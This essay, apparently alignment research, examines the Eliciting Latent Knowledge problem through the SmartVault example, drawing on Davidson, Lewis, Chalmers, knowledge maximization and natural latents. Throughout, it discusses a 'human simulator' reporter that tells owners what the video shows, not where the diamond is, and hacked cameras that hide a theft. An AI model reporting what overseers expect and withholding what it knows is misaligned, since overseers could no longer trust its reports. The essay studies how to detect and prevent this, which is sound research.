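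The other remedy uses the history of the predictor's terms. The name "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. Similarly, researchers could interpret the predictor while it trains and track the variable for diamonds from when it first appears. They might arrange the training data so that they know when to expect it. However, early in training, before the network has had any examples of a hacked camera, it may have a single variable for both the diamond and its picture. If that variable later divides into D and V, we can't determine from its history alone which one to translate as "diamond."

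### Allowing for explicable error

Davidson's principle of charity lets interpreters attribute errors to a speaker when those errors can be explained, so they should not simply count agreements. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge," in the 2001 collection, Davidson says that we can't deal with error one sentence at a time. To find a speaker right about some things, we have to find the speaker wrong about others.

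This does not help an owner who has been fooled. When a hack hides a theft, an owner who translates D as "the diamond is there" will read the predictor as denying something plainly visible on the screen. The owner can't put this down to a poor view, since the predictor has the same footage and usually forecasts it correctly. In fact, the owner is wrong about the diamond. A cautious owner might respond to the disagreement by inspecting the camera, but that would mean trusting the translation more than the video, and the owner would need an independent reason to think the translation correct.

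An interpreter who knows about the hack would get a different result, because by that interpreter's standards D is right in all four cases and V in only three. In his essay, Davidson imagines an extreme case, an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what would make a speaker accept any sentence. He argues that this interpreter would find our beliefs largely true, so they can't be mostly false. (*Causation, Interpretation and Omniscience* argues that the assumptions behind this argument conflict with his view that a belief is about whatever causes it.) But an interpreter who knew everything wouldn't need a reporter to find out where the diamond was.

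The principle of charity also causes a problem when the all-knowing interpreter applies it to the owner's own words. Suppose the owner accepts "the diamond is there" in every case except a theft in front of a working camera. The owner is then right in three cases out of four if the sentence is about the diamond, but in all four if it means that the video shows a diamond. An interpreter who simply counted how often the owner is right would conclude that the owner was asking about the video all along, and that a human simulator would be giving an honest answer.

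Here the allowance for error does help, because the hack explains the owner's one mistake. Davidson describes a similar case in which a speaker says "ratón" on seeing mice and then says it of a skillfully made mechanical mouse. The interpreter can find out whether the word covers mechanical mice by showing the speaker the mechanism and seeing what they say next. An owner who learns about the hack will take back the claim that the diamond is there. Davidson also came to think that an interpreter must consider a speaker's desires from the start, and owners who want a diamond will not accept a recording of one. This is good evidence about what the owner means, but it does not settle which of the predictor's variables has the same meaning.

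Davidson's later division of charity into two principles might help with that. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the principle of correspondence treats a speaker's beliefs as largely true, while the principle of coherence treats the speaker as largely rational. Suppose the interpreter has already translated another of the predictor's variables as "a robber is carrying the diamond away." The predictor then contradicts itself whenever a hack hides a theft if V means that the diamond is in the vault, but not if D does. So coherence favors the direct translator if the interpreter has translated the robber variable correctly. But an owner who thinks there is no robber has the same incentive to mistranslate that variable.

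### Common causes and triangulation

Davidson's most substantial revision concerns what beliefs are about. He tied meaning to the objects and events that cause a belief, and wrote that "communication begins where causes converge." Quine had tied the meaning of simple sentences to patterns of stimulation at the senses, but Davidson objected that those patterns could stay the same while the outside world was very different.

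Davidson admitted that a simple count of agreements might go against him. A passing rabbit can cause different beliefs in a speaker and an interpreter, and identical sensory stimulation might cause the same response in both more often than a rabbit does. He was willing to grant Quine this because he thought error has to be handled holistically anyway. The table shows the same pattern, with full agreement about the video and less about the diamond.

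Something therefore has to make the more distant cause the relevant one. In "The Second Person," Davidson asks why we say that a dog responds to a bell, and not to vibrating air near its ears or to the stimulation of its nerves. The vibrations would produce the response even without the bell, so they seem to be the more reliable cause. Davidson's answer is triangulation. When a child learns the word "table," the child finds tables similar, the teacher finds tables similar, and the teacher finds the child's responses to tables similar. The child is responding to whatever lies where a line from the child meets a line from the teacher, which in this case is the table. Davidson thinks triangulation is more than a way of checking what the child is responding to, because without a second creature that question would have no answer.

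Triangulation does not clearly favor D in the vault case. The child and the teacher see the table from different places, and neither can see the light that reaches the other's eyes, so the table is the obvious thing they share. The owner and the predictor receive the same video, so if we trace the causes of their responses backward, we reach a shared cause in the video before we reach the diamond. For the diamond to be the obvious thing they share, they would need separate sources of information about it, which they would have if the owner sometimes went into the vault and looked.

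A follower of Davidson could reply that people naturally group diamonds together and find it hard to say what different patterns of light have in common. But people also find it easy to group videos that show diamonds. Davidson says that this kind of learning requires a teacher and a learner with much the same inborn sense of similarity. People got theirs from evolution. Training might give a predictor a similar sense, but that would have to be tested.

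Davidson's discussion of "ratón" contains a more useful test. An interpreter who translates the word as "mouse" would be mistaken if squirrels also prompted it, because mice would then not be its "regular and exclusive cause." A hacked camera can turn V on without a diamond, so V fails this test for "the diamond is there." D passes, since it is on in exactly the two cases where the diamond is in the vault. But to run the test, someone has to stage thefts and hacks while knowing where the diamond is. This works for tricks people can devise, but it doesn't cover the ones they can't, which are the owners' main worry.

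The idea of a usual cause also resembles the Alignment Research Center's proposal to look for explanations inside a model. Such a method could check whether a forecast picture of a diamond has its usual explanation, without first finding D. It would raise an alarm in both hacked-camera cases, including the one where the diamond is still in the vault, though an owner might well accept that false alarm. For the method to work, researchers must be able to identify the usual explanation and recognize when it doesn't apply.

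Two features of the predictor make causes harder to use. First, its forecasts are about the future, and a theft that has not happened yet cannot cause anything. Davidson allows that beliefs can get their content indirectly, as when someone learns from books what a guanaco is, but he thinks such chains must end in direct contact with things. D would then have to inherit its content from variables that respond to present objects. Second, the predictor speaks no language, and Davidson denies that a creature that never communicates has thoughts. He thinks a mouse's ability to tell cats from trees does not give it the concept of a cat. So to use triangulation on the predictor, we have to drop part of Davidson's theory.

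### Lewis on natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam in the 1980s by arguing that some things are better candidates for reference than others. A good interpretation has to fit how people use their words, but it should also assign those words natural properties, which mark real similarities in the world. Having a certain mass is a natural property, unlike being either a diamond or an egg laid on a Tuesday. For Lewis, this requirement constrains which interpretations are correct whether or not anybody has stated it, so it is not just one more sentence for an interpretation to make true.

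We can add the condition to the four cases by giving each translation the following score:

agreement − λ × unnaturalness

Let d be the unnaturalness of "the diamond is in the vault", v the unnaturalness of "the video shows a diamond", and λ the weight we give to naturalness. D scores 3 − λd and V scores 4 − λv, so D scores higher if λ(v − d) is greater than 1. This seems achievable, because diamonds are made of carbon atoms in a regular arrangement, while videos of diamonds share no such physical structure.

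However, the score has the same form as training with a complexity penalty, which can favor the human simulator. Lewis measures simplicity in the world, by how easily we could define a property in terms of the most basic ones. A training penalty instead measures how much computation, or how long a program, it takes to get an answer out of the predictor's network. The predictor has to compute the video anyway, so V may be easy to read off, while D could be spread over a million nodes. Naturalness supports the direct translator only if we can get training to prefer what is simple in the world over what is simple in the network.

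We also can't just make λ very large. c.trout gives the example of jade, a word that people in 1763 used for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which they could not tell apart. If λ were large enough, the preference for natural properties would make their word refer to only one of these minerals, and many of their ordinary remarks about jade would be false.

### Maximizing knowledge

Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, proposed that reference maximizes knowledge rather than truth. In a later example of his, Emanuel sees a stranger, Celia, and makes up a detailed character and life story for her from her face alone. None of it is true of Celia, but by chance all of it is true of Elsie, whom he has never heard of. If we maximize the number of true sentences, Emanuel's "she" refers to Elsie. If we maximize knowledge, it refers to Celia, because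 he knows that she is standing in front of him and knows nothing about Elsie. Williamson also complained that Davidson's principle of charity rewards an interpretation on which Stone Age people accept many truths of quantum mechanics.

Knowledge maximization looks promising for the vault because it doesn't count a guess that happens to be true. Suppose the predictor does know where the diamond is. If D means "the diamond is there," the predictor has knowledge in all four cases. If V means it, the predictor has knowledge in at most two, because when the camera is hacked, V is on whether or not the diamond is there, so it is either wrong or right by luck. If we counted truths instead, with the facts as the standard, D would win by only four to three. So knowledge maximization favors the direct translator more strongly, but it assumes that a predictor can know things, which Cappelen and Dever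 doubt.

Applying the principle to the owner reverses the result. The owner's verdict is knowledge in all four cases if we read it as a claim about the video, but only in the two cases with a working camera if we read it as a claim about the diamond. The principle would therefore favor reading the owner's sentence to mean that the video shows a diamond, and by a wider margin than when we counted truths.

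*Fixing Reference by Maximising Knowledge* (2025) describes a similar problem with names. A speaker meets a butcher called Jones at the market. The next day they see Smith raking leaves in the distance, take him for Jones, and accept "Jones is raking leaves." Intuitively, "Jones" still refers to Jones. But in a small set of sentences about the two men, including "Jones is this guy," four express knowledge if the name refers to Jones and six do if it refers to Smith. The paper then tries counting the different things the speaker knows, so that several ways of saying the same thing count only once. This count correctly favours Jones, by four to two.

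The same change helps with the vault. Suppose the owner also accepts or rejects "the video shows a diamond" in each case. If "the diamond is there" means the same as "the video shows a diamond", the two sentences express only four different pieces of knowledge. If "the diamond is there" is about the diamond itself, they express six, four about the video and two about the diamond, so charity picks the intended reading.

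It wins only narrowly, though. In the paper's example, the speaker might also have phrases like "that guy" for Jones, which express what the speaker knows about him without using his name. Once we include enough of these, the two readings tie at seven each, and "Jones" could refer to anything. The same problem arises in the vault example. If the owner also says "the stone is there" and means the diamond, that sentence already expresses the two pieces of knowledge about it. Both readings of "the diamond is there" then score six. The paper argues that its objections apply equally to maximizing true belief. McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and knowledge maximization*, also rejects Williamson's principle, along with two fallback positions.

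Even if someone repaired the principle, the owners could not use it to choose between D and V until they knew which of the predictor's states were knowledge. To find out, they would have to compare those states with the diamond's actual location. Williamson does not claim that the principle explains how we know anything in a particular case.

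## Whether knowledge can be attributed from a model's internals without a translation

The SmartVault's owners could choose between D and V if they could find out which of the predictor's states amount to knowledge before anyone had translated those states into English. Davidson's radical interpreter can't do this with a speaker because, according to *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), the evidence cannot include detailed information about what the speaker believes. Davidson's case against untranslatable languages relies on the same restriction. If beliefs can be discovered only through translation, nobody could discover a system's beliefs first and find out afterwards that they have no translation.

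Researchers who study a neural network have more evidence, since they can read and change all its weights and activations (the values its units take on a given input). This evidence might give us the independent way of identifying beliefs that Davidson thought we lacked.

### Lewis's Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, posed a larger version of Davidson's problem. We start with all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, which particles make up his body, and what he would do if things were different. From these facts alone, we have to work out his beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same beliefs and desires as he would express them, and what his sentences mean. For example, Karl might accept the sentence "Ownsnay isyay itewhay," but until we know his language, this doesn't tell us whether he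 believes that snow is white.

Davidson begins with the sentences Karl accepts. Lewis thought this put too much emphasis on language. He preferred to first work out Karl's beliefs and desires, as we would express them, from everything Karl does and all the evidence he has had. He treated Karl's speech at this stage as just more behavior, and asked what Karl's sentences mean only afterward.

This order suits a predictor that speaks no language, since we could attribute beliefs to it even though it has no words to translate. But we could express every belief we attributed this way, because Lewis specifies each belief with a sentence, and at this first stage the sentence is in our language.

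Lewis also uses fewer of the physical facts about Karl than one might expect. His six principles for getting from those facts to Karl's mind relate Karl's attitudes to his senses, actions and speech, but none of them mentions what happens inside his head. Under these principles, we should take Karl to believe and want what he ought to, and to have good reasons for what he does. He should be truthful in his language, which should have finitely many rules. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, and they should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

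Lewis's version of charity improves on a simple count of agreements. He thought we should allow for Karl's evidence and attribute to him even the mistakes we would have made in his place. In the vault, this weakens the case for V. The predictor has learned from far more footage than the owner will ever watch, and perhaps anyone who had learned from all of it would conclude that the diamond was gone. An owner who follows Lewis should therefore expect to disagree with the predictor sometimes. But to know when, the owner would have to know what all that footage supports, which is what the owner wanted to learn from a reporter.

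Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, not how anyone could find out. If two different accounts of Karl's beliefs satisfied every principle perfectly, he would conclude that we had missed a principle, though he admitted that this was an article of faith. He also allowed that when no account fits perfectly, several compromises might be equally good. D and V could be two such compromises. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically, in a way that would have been right if Karl were a unique being.

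### Chalmers and the thought log

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, turns Lewis's thought experiment into a research program. A propositional attitude is a belief, desire, degree of confidence or other attitude toward a proposition, such as the proposition that it is hot outside. Chalmers wants to interpret AI systems in terms of these attitudes because a list of active concepts doesn't determine which proposition the system represents. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans."

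Chalmers follows Lewis rather than Davidson because Lewis lets the interpreter use internal mechanisms. Lewis starts from the physical facts about Karl, the person being interpreted. Chalmers starts instead from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, but interpreting an AI system nearly is one, since we can know almost all the computational facts about it. Chalmers wants to produce a "thought log," a running list of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, and then a judgment, with confidence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win.

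Chalmers draws on two ideas from philosophical theories of mental content to get from computation to attitudes. Many of these theories share both ideas. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about, so a unit that typically responds to cats may represent cats. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it.

An experiment he describes combines the two. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a probe, a separate small model that reads the network's activations. The probe could detect whether there was a black piece on a particular square. When the researchers altered the activations to match those for a white piece, the network made moves consistent with a white piece on that square. This is evidence about what the network represents, and the researchers obtained it without interpreting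 any statements from the network about the board.

But the researchers already had the sentence "There is a black piece on e4" and knew when it was true. Chalmers considers this a serious limitation of probing. Each proposition normally needs its own probe, and training one requires cases where people know whether the proposition is true, so the method won't find a proposition that nobody had thought of.

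Chalmers leaves room for systems whose concepts differ from ours. Lewis considered only propositions that we or Karl could express, but Chalmers thinks we should be open to propositions that neither language can express. Recording them may require new notation, which might capture them only imperfectly. He also expects that categories such as belief and desire may need refining, and he would include maplike representations without sentence structure. One objection is that human psychology may be a poor guide to AI. He replies that a system with beliefs and desires must at least tend to do what it believes will satisfy its desires, since this is plausibly part of what it means to have them.

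None of this gives us a way to find a proposition we can't express. If we understood one well enough to write it down, we would have extended our language to express it. A symbol that only meant "whatever this activation represents" would help the vault's owners no more than Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish" would.

### Davidson on what a computer thinks

Davidson doubted that we could learn what a computer thinks by examining its program. In "Turing's Test," a 1990 essay in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he discusses the test Alan Turing proposed to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator types questions to a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson objects that the interrogator can't connect the computer's words with anything in the world. A programmer who understands English may have supplied all the links between the words, in which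 case the replies have meaning but the computer means nothing by them.

Davidson proposes bringing the computer into the open and watching what it responds to, for long enough to learn how it came to respond that way. This requires more evidence from outside the machine but none from inside it. He concludes that a computer could think, but only if a human interpreter could understand its thinking, it physically resembled a person in important ways, and it had an appropriate history.

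In "Representation and Interpretation," from the same year, Davidson explains why knowing a system's internals wouldn't be enough. Someone who copied a person molecule by molecule might know everything about the copy's physics without knowing anything about its thoughts. Similarly, knowing a computer's program isn't enough to determine what its symbols stand for, because the program only specifies how to handle them according to their form. This is right about the program alone, but researchers who study a predictor also know what was in the footage it received, and they can stage a theft and see which activations change. This gives them evidence about how the symbols are connected to the world, which Davidson found missing.

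Davidson's second argument is harder to answer with extra evidence. We identify beliefs partly by how they ought to fit together. If we are certain someone believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and she says something that seems to show she also believes Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misinterpreted her. Davidson argues that no description of a program contains this "ought," so the categories we use for thoughts may not match any categories in the program.

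He compares this to counting sheep after forgetting the words "sheep" and "goat." He can still list the sheep as animals 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12, but the list gives him no general rule for telling sheep from goats. The owners of the vault have a similar list, of activations from videos in which they know the diamond is safe, but they need a rule that works for new videos. Davidson gives a reason to doubt that anyone could state an exact rule in terms of activations. But he accepts that rough explanations of the mental in physical terms often succeed, and a rough rule might be enough for monitoring the vault.

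Davidson's example of an airline timetable is more helpful to the owners. We can learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesday mornings. He denies that the computer knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. To have one belief, it would need a great many others. Until then, he writes, we can say that information is "represented in the system," but not that the system has it.

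People at an airport can use the computer's flight times even if it has no concept of Tuesday. Likewise, the owners want the information about the diamond whether or not the predictor has beliefs. But people entered the flight times and meant something by them, whereas the predictor's variables arose in training without anyone giving them a meaning, so we need some other reason to say that they represent a diamond.

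### Seven signs that a model knew better

Christiano and colleagues offer the beginnings of such a reason. They don't define knowledge, but they list informal signs that a model "knew" a better answer than the one it gave. Suppose that on some input the model answers a question with A when A′ would have been better. The signs are roughly as follows, where "loss" is the measure of error that training reduces:

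1. The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, Z.
2. A and A′ are very different answers.
3. Z has observable effects, and people approximately understand them.
4. The model understands how people talk about the matter, and would answer correctly where people can work out Z, if that lowered its loss.
5. Z matters to the loss, so the best output would be different if Z were different.
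6. Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation helps the model achieve a lower loss.
7. Because of that feature, the model's output on this input has a much lower loss than it would if A were the better answer.

These are not necessary conditions, and Christiano and colleagues leave the final judgment to humans. But they would regard a case that clearly shows all seven as compelling evidence against a proposed solution to ELK.

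The sixth sign is the most useful in the vault example. Like Davidson's test for a regular and exclusive cause, it favors D over V and requires test cases in which someone knows where the diamond is.

The seventh sign raises a problem that Christiano and colleagues don't discuss. When a hacked camera hides a theft, the model forecasts a diamond on the screen just as accurately as it would if the diamond were still in the vault. So the seventh sign seems to be missing when the question is whether the diamond is there.

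The owner would do better to ask whether anyone tampered with the camera. If the robber had taken the diamond without tampering, the video would have shown an empty pedestal and the forecast would have been wrong. So whether the predictor counts as knowing depends on the question and on which alternative we compare with the actual world. Christiano and colleagues say only that the alternative should be "some kind of counterfactual."

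The signs also depend on human language. The first requires a question that people can ask, the third requires people to understand Z's effects, and the fourth concerns how people talk about Z. The last three depend on language because nobody can check whether a feature is correlated with Z without specifying Z somehow, even though the correlation could exist if nobody had a word for Z. So we can use the signs to show that a model failed to give us an answer it had to a question we asked, but not to learn about what we cannot ask. This limit is acceptable for narrow elicitation. It also means that a case with all seven signs is never an example of an alien concept, and Davidson could accept every such case.

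### Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a more systematic test for language models. They examine a model's internals because the usual behavioral tests work badly. We can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. A language model can't collect the dollar and may have no preference for receiving it. Models that now carry out long tasks as agents give us more behavior to study than the ones Herrmann and Levinstein had in mind, but the SmartVault predictor only forecasts video.

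One approach is to look for a mechanism by which a model internally tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag to determine its output. The more fully a candidate meets four conditions, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

| Condition | What it requires | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tags are mostly right where the model should know the truth | Sentences and their truth values |
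| Coherence | The tags are logically consistent and stay the same under rewording | Sentences and their logical relations |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the tags works across different subjects | Sentences on different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the tags to produce its output | A way to tell better output from worse |

Herrmann and Levinstein compare accuracy with Davidson's principle of charity. An interpreter starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, rather than with monetary policy. But on questions that are easy enough to test, truth coincides with many other properties. In earlier work, they examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to detect true sentences. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France," even after some training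 on other negated sentences.

We can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model should not reject both "even" and "odd." However, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the property of being believed by most Westerners could also pass a coherence test. A probe that found this property would closely resemble the human simulator.

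If a model represented truth the same way across subjects, researchers could extend a probe from subjects they can check to subjects they can't. There is some evidence against such uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the activation pattern that separates true from false could differ even between positive and negated sentences about cities.

The use condition, which requires that a model rely on a representation, depends least on a human sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model then advises someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

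Researchers could try something similar with D and V. Switching off V might remove the diamond from the forecast video and change nothing else. Switching off D might change only a later scene, in which the owner opens the vault in front of a working camera and finds an empty pedestal. People can describe both videos, and the comparison requires neither the owner's opinion about the original footage nor a real theft. But researchers would have to find D, which may be impractical if it is spread over a million nodes.

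The four conditions differ in how much they require from us, but the definition behind them assumes there is a sentence to tag. A language model receives sentences as input, but a video predictor doesn't, so its states don't mark any sentence as true until a person pairs them with one. In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking more closely at how a model represents possibilities, which might not be sentence by sentence.

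Herrmann and Levinstein can also imagine a representation that in some sense plays the role of a belief but that we can't easily interpret or measure. They would not count it as a belief, because their standard includes being useful to us. Davidson similarly says in "Representation and Interpretation" that what we could not interpret is not thought, but he means that no thought is there, while they mean that calling the representation a belief would not help us. The breaker in the ELK game needs only the possibility that such a state exists and affects what the model does, which Herrmann and Levinstein leave open.

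### Finding that a state matters before knowing what it means

Researchers can test whether part of a predictor matters, without saying what it represents, by scrambling its activations and seeing whether the forecasts get worse. Davidson's interpreter had no comparable evidence. The test is also a partial reply to Rorty, who would see no difference between alien knowledge and numbers that aren't about anything. If scrambling one group of variables worsened only the forecasts of what happens after certain nights, we would have reason to think those variables carried information about something that happens on those nights, even if we could not say what.

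The answer is only partial because a state can affect the forecasts without being about anything. A network may contain values that merely keep other values within a workable range, and scrambling those would ruin the forecasts too. To show that a state is about something, researchers have to find what it varies with, which requires describing the inputs or events in the researchers' own terms.

They could still estimate how much they had failed to put into words. Suppose they described as many of the predictor's variables as they could, then built a second predictor that used only what the descriptions captured. The gap in performance would be:

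loss of the second predictor − loss of the original

This test is a reconstruction that none of the authors discussed here proposes. A large gap would show that the original relied on something the descriptions had left out. Tools that turn activations into text could help write the descriptions, but fluent text alone would not show that the gap had closed. A gap that stayed open would not prove that anything was untranslatable, since the missing description might be very long, or nobody might have found it yet.

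Internal evidence therefore considerably weakens one step of the case for dissolving the problem. We can no longer infer that a predictor's state contains no information worth having just because we can't translate it. Davidson also claims that we could never have grounds for attributing a particular belief that we cannot express. That claim survives, because every method discussed here for saying what a state represents uses human descriptions. Even if the untranslated remainder is not thought, as Davidson could insist, its information may still be useful. By his account the timetable computer doesn't think either, but people can use its information to catch a plane.

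## Whether agents that predict alike must have translatable concepts

Davidson denies that we can make sense of a scheme that fits all possible evidence but can't be translated into ours. We can ask a more modest question using probability theory. Suppose two agents assign the same probability to everything they might observe, but explain it with different hidden variables. Does the value of one agent's variable always determine the value of the other's? If so, the second variable is a function of the first, and a rule for translating the first into the second exists, though it may be long.

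### One toss and many tosses

Alice thinks a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and finds the two equally likely. Bob thinks it is either 0.4 or 0.6, also equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on a single toss, because each pair averages 0.5. If the coin can be tossed only once, Alice and Bob will make the same predictions about everything they could observe.

Yet neither variable is a function of the other. If Alice's 0.8 corresponded to Bob's 0.6, and her 0.2 to his 0.4, the coin would have to land heads both 80% and 60% of the time in the same cases, which is impossible. The opposite pairing is even further off, since it would require both 80% and 40%. So two agents can agree perfectly about the evidence and still have no translation between their hidden variables.

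A follower of Davidson could point out that we have just described both models in English, so neither is an untranslatable scheme. It is also unclear whether Alice and Bob have two different concepts or different beliefs about one quantity, the coin's bias, and Davidson expects this kind of indeterminacy. Both points are fair, but neither helps anyone work out the value of Alice's variable from Bob's.

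Alice's and Bob's predictions differ once the same coin is tossed a second time. Alice gives two heads a probability of ½(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.34, while Bob gives it ½(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.26. After one head, she expects another with probability 0.68 and he expects it with probability 0.52. Their apparent difference in concepts is now a disagreement they can test.

Bob could match Alice's predictions for two tosses and still model the coin differently. He could suppose that it has two heads with probability 0.18, has two tails with probability 0.18, and is otherwise fair. This gives the same 0.34 for two heads, and it also matches Alice's predictions for three tosses. They first disagree at the fourth toss, where she gives four heads a probability of about 0.206 and he gives it 0.22.

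If the number of tosses is unlimited, two agents who agree about how likely every possible sequence of tosses is must also agree about how likely each bias is, because the proportion of heads settles at the coin's bias. Bruno de Finetti proved a general version of this in the 1930s, for agents who think the order of the tosses doesn't matter. Each agent could work out the bias from a long enough record of tosses, and since they share the record, their variables must match.

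### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when, in general, a translation must exist. In their setup, Alice and Bob divide the evidence into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the first 500 tosses of a coin and the next 500. They agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂. Alice explains the evidence with a latent A, a variable in her model that is not directly observed, and Bob with a latent B.

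Both latents must satisfy a condition called mediation. A mediates if it accounts for everything that connects the two parts, so that someone who knows A can learn nothing more about one part from the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A)

The other condition is redundancy, which means that either part is enough on its own to work out A:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. A simple example is the number printed on both halves of a torn raffle ticket, if the halves have nothing else in common. You can read the number off either half, and once you know it, you can't learn anything more about one half by looking at the other.

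They prove that if A is a natural latent and B mediates, B determines A. Given the value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both always equal A, so A is independent of itself given B. A quantity is independent of itself only if it has one possible value, so A has only one possible value given B. If B is also natural, A determines B too. If it isn't, Bob's variable B may contain information that Alice's variable A lacks, much as an AI's model may include bacteria that the map c drops.

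If Alice knows only that B mediates, no weaker condition on A would give her the same guarantee. Bob might simply use X₁ as his latent, which mediates because X₂ can't tell someone who knows X₁ anything more about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant. A comment on *Natural Latents* adds that this half of the theorem has to assume that A mediates. Otherwise Alice could choose a variable with only one possible value, which is trivially a function of everything.

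This result applies to the game between builder and breaker, if the builder picks a human concept and the breaker picks any predictor whose variables mediate. If the concept is natural, translation is guaranteed. If the concept mediates but isn't redundant, the breaker can find a predictor that defeats the translation. The builder then loses the guarantee for every possible predictor, but the concept may still be translatable, since a particular predictor may well share it.

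Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Let H(A | B) be the average uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B. Then:

H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med measures how far B falls short of mediating, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about A that remains after seeing one part of the evidence. In the worked example, Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and does the same with another 1,000 tosses. She initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The two batches nearly always give the same majority, and seeing one leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. So the coin's bias can leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

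Carol's majority is a coarse summary of the bias. The exact bias wouldn't pass the test, because no finite number of tosses can determine it. A looser redundancy condition requires only that both parts of the evidence provide the same information about the latent, whether or not they determine it. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a latent meets this condition, there is also one that approximately meets the strict one. However, their post about *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the proof, which left the problem open.

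For the concepts it covers, the theorem gives a better reason to believe that a map like c exists than Davidson's argument does, because it doesn't depend on disputed claims about truth or what counts as thought. But the theorem applies only to variables that meet particular conditions, while Davidson's conclusion was about every possible scheme.

### Which human concepts qualify

Temperature is probably the best example. Any moderately large portion of a gas at equilibrium in a container has nearly the same temperature, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the details of a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell also mention the color of a bicycle, which you can work out from any small patch of a photograph of it. The color is redundant across the patches, but it doesn't account for everything that connects them.

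Many systems lose most details of their earlier state but keep some features almost unchanged. Such a feature is approximately a natural latent between the earlier state and the later one. Many of our words for lasting objects and their locations plausibly refer to features of this kind. For example, if nobody moves a diamond, it will be in the same place at noon as at nine, however much the air around it has changed.

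Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must have picked out most of the candidate meanings beforehand. They also expect systems with limited capacity to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observed variables. Both arguments are reasons for optimism, but the theorem proves neither conclusion, and babies resemble their parents much more than a trained network resembles its owners.

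Facts that leave only one trace are not redundant. If a person thinks of a number and never mentions it, no second piece of evidence reveals it. Similarly, whether someone stole a painting or had permission to take it may depend on one unrecorded conversation. Fakes are a more serious difficulty, because a good forger deliberately removes the additional evidence that would distinguish a fake from the real thing.

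Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea to whole systems of concepts. In *Condensation*, Abram Demski explains it using the example of an information desk whose clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, so information that several answers have in common should go in shared notebooks. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organizing the same information have approximately matching variables, so that people who use them can "translate between their different conceptual schemes." But nearly perfect organization is not always possible, and the theory does not account for how much computation is needed.

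Images may be among the harder cases. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a picture of a tree, with one variable for the tree's rough shape and others for its branches. If the tree is much bigger than any branch, we can work out its shape without looking at a particular branch, and the variables stay distinct. If the tree and its branches are closer in size, information about the branches gets mixed into the variable for the tree. He suspects that the colors at different points in a visual scene often can't be organized in the way his strongest uniqueness results require. This is a little discouraging for the SmartVault example, where the predictor forecasts video.

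Another of his examples is a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random. One model might have a variable for the walker's position at step 500, while another has variables for the positions at steps 480 and 520. No variable in the second model matches the first model's, but the variables for steps 480 and 520 together locate the walker at step 500 to within a few paces. Davidson could call this a local failure to translate single words, which disappears once we translate several words together.

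### What the theorem guarantees in the vault

We can apply the theorem to the SmartVault by treating the owner as Alice, the predictor as Bob, and two stretches of the camera footage as X₁ and X₂. This is a reconstruction, since Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss the case. Redundancy requires that anyone could work out the owner's latent from the footage. But the footage is identical in REAL′, where the diamond is genuine, and FAKE′, where the camera is hacked, so anything computed from it is the same in both. This means "the diamond is in the vault" can't be a natural latent over the footage, although "the video shows a diamond" can. The guarantee therefore covers only concepts for which the direct map c and the indirect map c* agree.

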